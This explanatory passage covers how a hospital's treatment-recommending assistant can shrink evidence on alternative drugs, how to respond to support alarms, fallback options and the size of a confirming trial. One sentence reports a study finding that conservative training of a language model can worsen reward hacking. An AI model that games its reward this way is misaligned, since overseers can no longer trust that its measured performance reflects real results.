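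When doctors follow the assistant's advice, the hospital also collects less evidence about the alternatives. Suppose the assistant recommends B for mild infections, for which 80% of patients used to get A. If doctors accept the advice 90% of the time and otherwise choose as before, A's share falls to 8%. If in the next round they choose A in only 8% of the cases where they don't accept the advice, matching the new log, its share falls to 0.8%. The hospital would soon have few recent patients on A to compare with those on B.

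*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a language model more conservatively on a fixed dataset can worsen reward hacking when the model later continues to learn from new replies.

Hospitals can limit these problems by recording what the assistant recommended and whether the doctor saw it. They can then calculate support from decisions made without advice, and keep the log from before launch as a separate reference. Withholding advice for a small random share of patients would continue to provide independent decisions, unless doctors have already learned to make the choices the assistant usually recommends.

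### Responding to an alarm

The mildest response is to show the doctor the evidence. For the kidney patient, the screen could read "B: 0 of 100 similar patients; A: 100 patients, 40 recovered." This is more informative than a confidence score, and a false alarm does little harm because the doctor can see that the count is adequate. Where possible, the count should exclude cases in which the doctor followed the assistant.

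Deferring is safer if doctors tend to accept whatever the screen recommends, but it has greater drawbacks when most flags are false. In the 10,000-recommendation example, deferring on every flag would withhold 490 supported recommendations to stop 180 unsupported ones. Reviewing all 670 flags for ten minutes each would take about 112 hours. A hospital could defer only where a mistake would do serious harm and show the count in other cases.

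If the log has many similar patients but few or none who received the recommended treatment, the assistant can fall back to usual practice, because the log records how those patients responded to the usual treatment. This doesn't suit a six-year-old if the log covers only adults, because usual practice would then mean treating the child as an adult. An assistant that writes replies can fall back on an approved type of answer, such as telling the patient to call the clinic.

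Finding out whether B would help kidney patients would take a randomised trial, because none of these responses reveals it. The trial would need about 385 patients on each drug to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recovery from 40% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. A hospital that sees 100 kidney patients a year would take nearly eight years to enrol both groups, so it would need to work with other hospitals.
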